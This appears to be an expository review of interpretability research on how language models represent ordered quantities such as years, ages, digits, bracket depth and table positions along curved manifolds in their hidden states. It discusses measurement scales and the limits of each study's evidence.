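If a quantity lies on a curve, the straight-line distance between two hidden states can be misleading. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, distance should be measured along the curve.

They start with a set of values, such as years, and a distance d between them. The theorem rests on two assumptions about the vectors that represent these values, after scaling each to length 1:

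- The values and vectors correspond one to one, and the vector changes continuously with the value.
- For values close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors is a smooth function g of d², the same everywhere on the curve, and falls as d² increases from zero.

By the theorem, the length of any path along the curve is then √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path among the values, where g′(0), the slope of g at zero, is negative. For two vectors u and v of length 1, the squared distance |u − v|² is 2 − 2u·v. When d is small, this is approximately −2g′(0)d², so a short step along the curve is about √(−2g′(0)) times d long. A longer path is made up of many such steps, so the same factor applies to its total length, however the curve bends.

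On a circle of period 100, for example, the arc from 10 to 60 is five times as long as the arc from 10 to 20, as expected for an evenly spaced code. The straight-line distance is only about 3.2 times as long.

The smoothness assumption can fail. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of two months or two years falls roughly exponentially with the time d between them. If cosine similarity fell the same way, the length of a short step would be proportional to √d. Dividing each step into 100 would then make the path ten times as long, and its length would grow without limit as the steps got smaller. Keeping only the first few principal components smooths the curve and avoids this problem.

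Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine the scale type, because d can be any distance, such as the difference between two numbers or between their logarithms. For any curve of finite length, a researcher can define a distance that matches the path lengths. The theorem is informative only when the researcher proposes a distance independently and checks whether it fits.

When one does fit, only the unit of distance remains undetermined. Positions along the curve also depend on the choice of starting point, so they form an interval scale if d is the ordinary difference and a log-interval scale if d is logarithmic.

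### Years and ages

Modell and colleagues tested several distances. In GPT-2 small, the years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But path lengths along the curve did not match ordinary differences between years, because more recent years were further apart. The researchers therefore tried the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Path lengths correlated at 0.99 with differences on this scale.

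On this scale, 1939 is as far from 1979 as 1979 is from 1999, because each step halves the time before 2019. The step from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. The near-perfect order was compatible with both distances, so only the path lengths could distinguish them. However, Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic distance after the first distance had failed on the same data. A model released in another year would provide a better test, because the reference year, here 2019, should change too.

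The years studied by Karkada and colleagues should behave differently, because every one-year step has the same length in their theory. But the theory describes simple word embeddings, while GPT-2 processes the years through several layers, so the spacing may depend on the model as well as the text.

Modell and colleagues also examined text embeddings from OpenAI. Path lengths between dates correlated at 0.97 with distances around a yearly circle, but the evidence for a circle of colours was weaker. A simple distance usually fitted only after projection onto a few components, so the method doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a projection.

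The theorem concerns distances inside a model, not how the model uses them. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared distances inside Llama 3.1 8B with distances between its outputs. They used questions such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" and fitted one curve to the average hidden states for each answer at layer 28 and another to the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. For ages, distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.999, while straight-line distances between hidden states had a correlation of only 0.36 with distances along the second curve.

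The two curves must have similar spacing, because the correlation over the numbers 1 to 100 would have been about 0.76 if one had been linear and the other logarithmic. But this doesn't show that ages are evenly spaced as quantities. When a model is nearly certain of each answer, its output probabilities for an answer of 40 differ almost as much from those for 41 as from those for 90. Distance along the second curve then depends mostly on how many answers lie in between, much as it would in a ranking.

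Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced hidden states with points along the first curve. The model's answer then moved smoothly through neighbouring values, whereas points along a straight line made it jump between values that weren't neighbours. On average over their four tasks, answers along the curve stayed 2.8 times closer to those the model normally gives. The curve therefore affects the answer, but smooth movement through the ages in order doesn't show that equal distances along the curve change the answer by equal amounts.

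### A number line from comparisons alone

A model can represent items in order along a line even when its training contains no quantities. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small Transformers on 10, 15 or 20 arbitrary items with a hidden order. The training covered only pairs of neighbours, such as the third and fourth items, and the task was to identify which came first. Nothing indicated how large the gap between any two items was.

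The models nevertheless learned to compare items further apart. With 15 items, positions along the first principal component had a correlation of 0.96 with the hidden ranks. The models were also more confident when the items were further apart, which resembles the distance effect in people. These results come from the point in training when each model compared distant pairs best. Both the accuracy and the linear arrangement of the items deteriorated afterwards.

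Singh explains the line with a proof about a simplified model. Suppose each item must score at least γ more than the one before, and training otherwise keeps the items' vectors as short as possible. Any component of a vector that doesn't affect the score only adds length, so all the vectors end up on one line. Any gap wider than γ also adds unnecessary length, so the items are evenly spaced. With five items and γ = 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

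The trained models departed from this pattern, with wider gaps near both ends. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour, but the proof already allows for that. The training objective is a more likely cause, because it keeps improving as gaps widen, though by less and less. Widening a gap in the middle pushes half the items outwards, while widening the last gap moves only one item, so wide gaps carry a smaller penalty at the ends.

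An orderly line, even spacing and a distance effect therefore don't establish that a model represents a quantity. This is especially true for consecutive integers, whose ranks are also evenly spaced, so a rank code and an interval code for the numbers 1 to 9 can look identical. Numbers such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 can separate the two if the model ranks only these four, but a model that has learned the whole counting sequence could still place them by their ranks in it. A better test is whether the model uses the differences between numbers, as Haiku does when it calculates the space left on a line.

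Logarithmic spacing is harder to explain through ranks, because Singh's models stretched both ends of the line, not just the small-number end. Something else, such as how common each number is, would have to compress the large numbers.

### Brackets, indentation and tables

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B. They examined how deeply brackets are nested, how far lines of Python code are indented, and which row and column a table cell is in. They also grouped numbers in web text by powers of ten. For each quantity, they averaged the hidden states at each value and applied PCA to the averages.

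| Quantity | Values | Components for 90% of variance | Best probe result on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0 to 10 | 1 | 53 to 57% correct |
| Table column | 0 to 8 | 1 | 98 to 100% correct |
| Indentation | 0 to 5 | 2 to 3 | 94 to 95% correct |
| Table row | 0 to 14 | 1 to 4 | 75 to 82% correct |
| Power of ten | 0 to 8 | 4 to 5 | R² of 0.54 to 0.69 |

The high share of variance on one component doesn't establish even an ordinal scale for bracket depths 2 to 10, although it makes depth look particularly linear. A code that only distinguished "outside all brackets" from "inside some brackets" would have all its variance on one component. Gemma 2 2B seems to fit this simpler explanation, since its average for depth 0 points in its own direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical.

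The bracket probe also got at least 99% of its training examples right, but a far smaller share of held-out ones. Bassi and Tomar suggest that it learned accidental links between depth and particular bracket characters. They also propose that the line is clean because a token's identity reveals its depth. But a bracket's depth depends on the brackets before it, just as a character count depends on the characters before it.

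The evidence for rows and indentation is stronger, although these codes need more dimensions. In Qwen, some attention heads rearranged the averages for indentation but kept them roughly in order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77. The corresponding heads for powers of ten had rank correlations of at most 0.23. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues also found curves for row and column numbers in large tables, similar in shape to the curve for characters.

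Bassi and Tomar then replaced three directions of the hidden state with values from a token at another level. For indentation in Qwen, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 90% to about 38%, while replacing random directions had almost no effect. The three directions therefore hold most of the information the probe uses. The experiment measured only the probe's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model uses those directions to indent its own code.

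They found that none of the 20 most responsive features in either Gemma model rose or fell steadily with the power of ten, whereas linear probes recovered a logarithmic line from arithmetic prompts. This may be because numbers play many roles in web text, an explanation like the one Yuchi and colleagues suggested for scientific papers.

### Where zero lies

Singh also examined the digits from 0 to 9 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first principal component mainly separated 0 from the other nine digits. The second component followed the order of the digits, with a correlation of about 0.81. In some middle layers, a linear probe trained on nine digits predicted the tenth less accurately than guessing the average would have.

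This complicates any test for a fixed zero. Suppose the digits 1 to 9 lie one unit apart on a line, and 0 lies 20 units to the side of where the line would reach zero. Then 4 is about 20.4 units from 0 and 8 is about 21.5, so doubling the number barely changes its distance.

A ratio scale is still possible despite the displacement, because a later layer could use only the position along the line. But the displacement makes the hidden state for the digit 0 a poor origin for measuring distances. Singh suggests that 0 stands apart because people use it differently from the other digits. For instance, it rarely begins a number. Singh gave the model each digit without surrounding text, so 0 may be less isolated from the other digits when it appears in a calculation.

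Bassi and Tomar's results for bracket depth, indentation and rows suggest that zero is often a separate category. In Gemma 2 2B, several features were among the most responsive in more than one task, and all of these responded mainly to the value 0. They interpret these features as marking the beginning of a structure. Such a feature distinguishes zero from all other values but doesn't encode how far each one is from zero.
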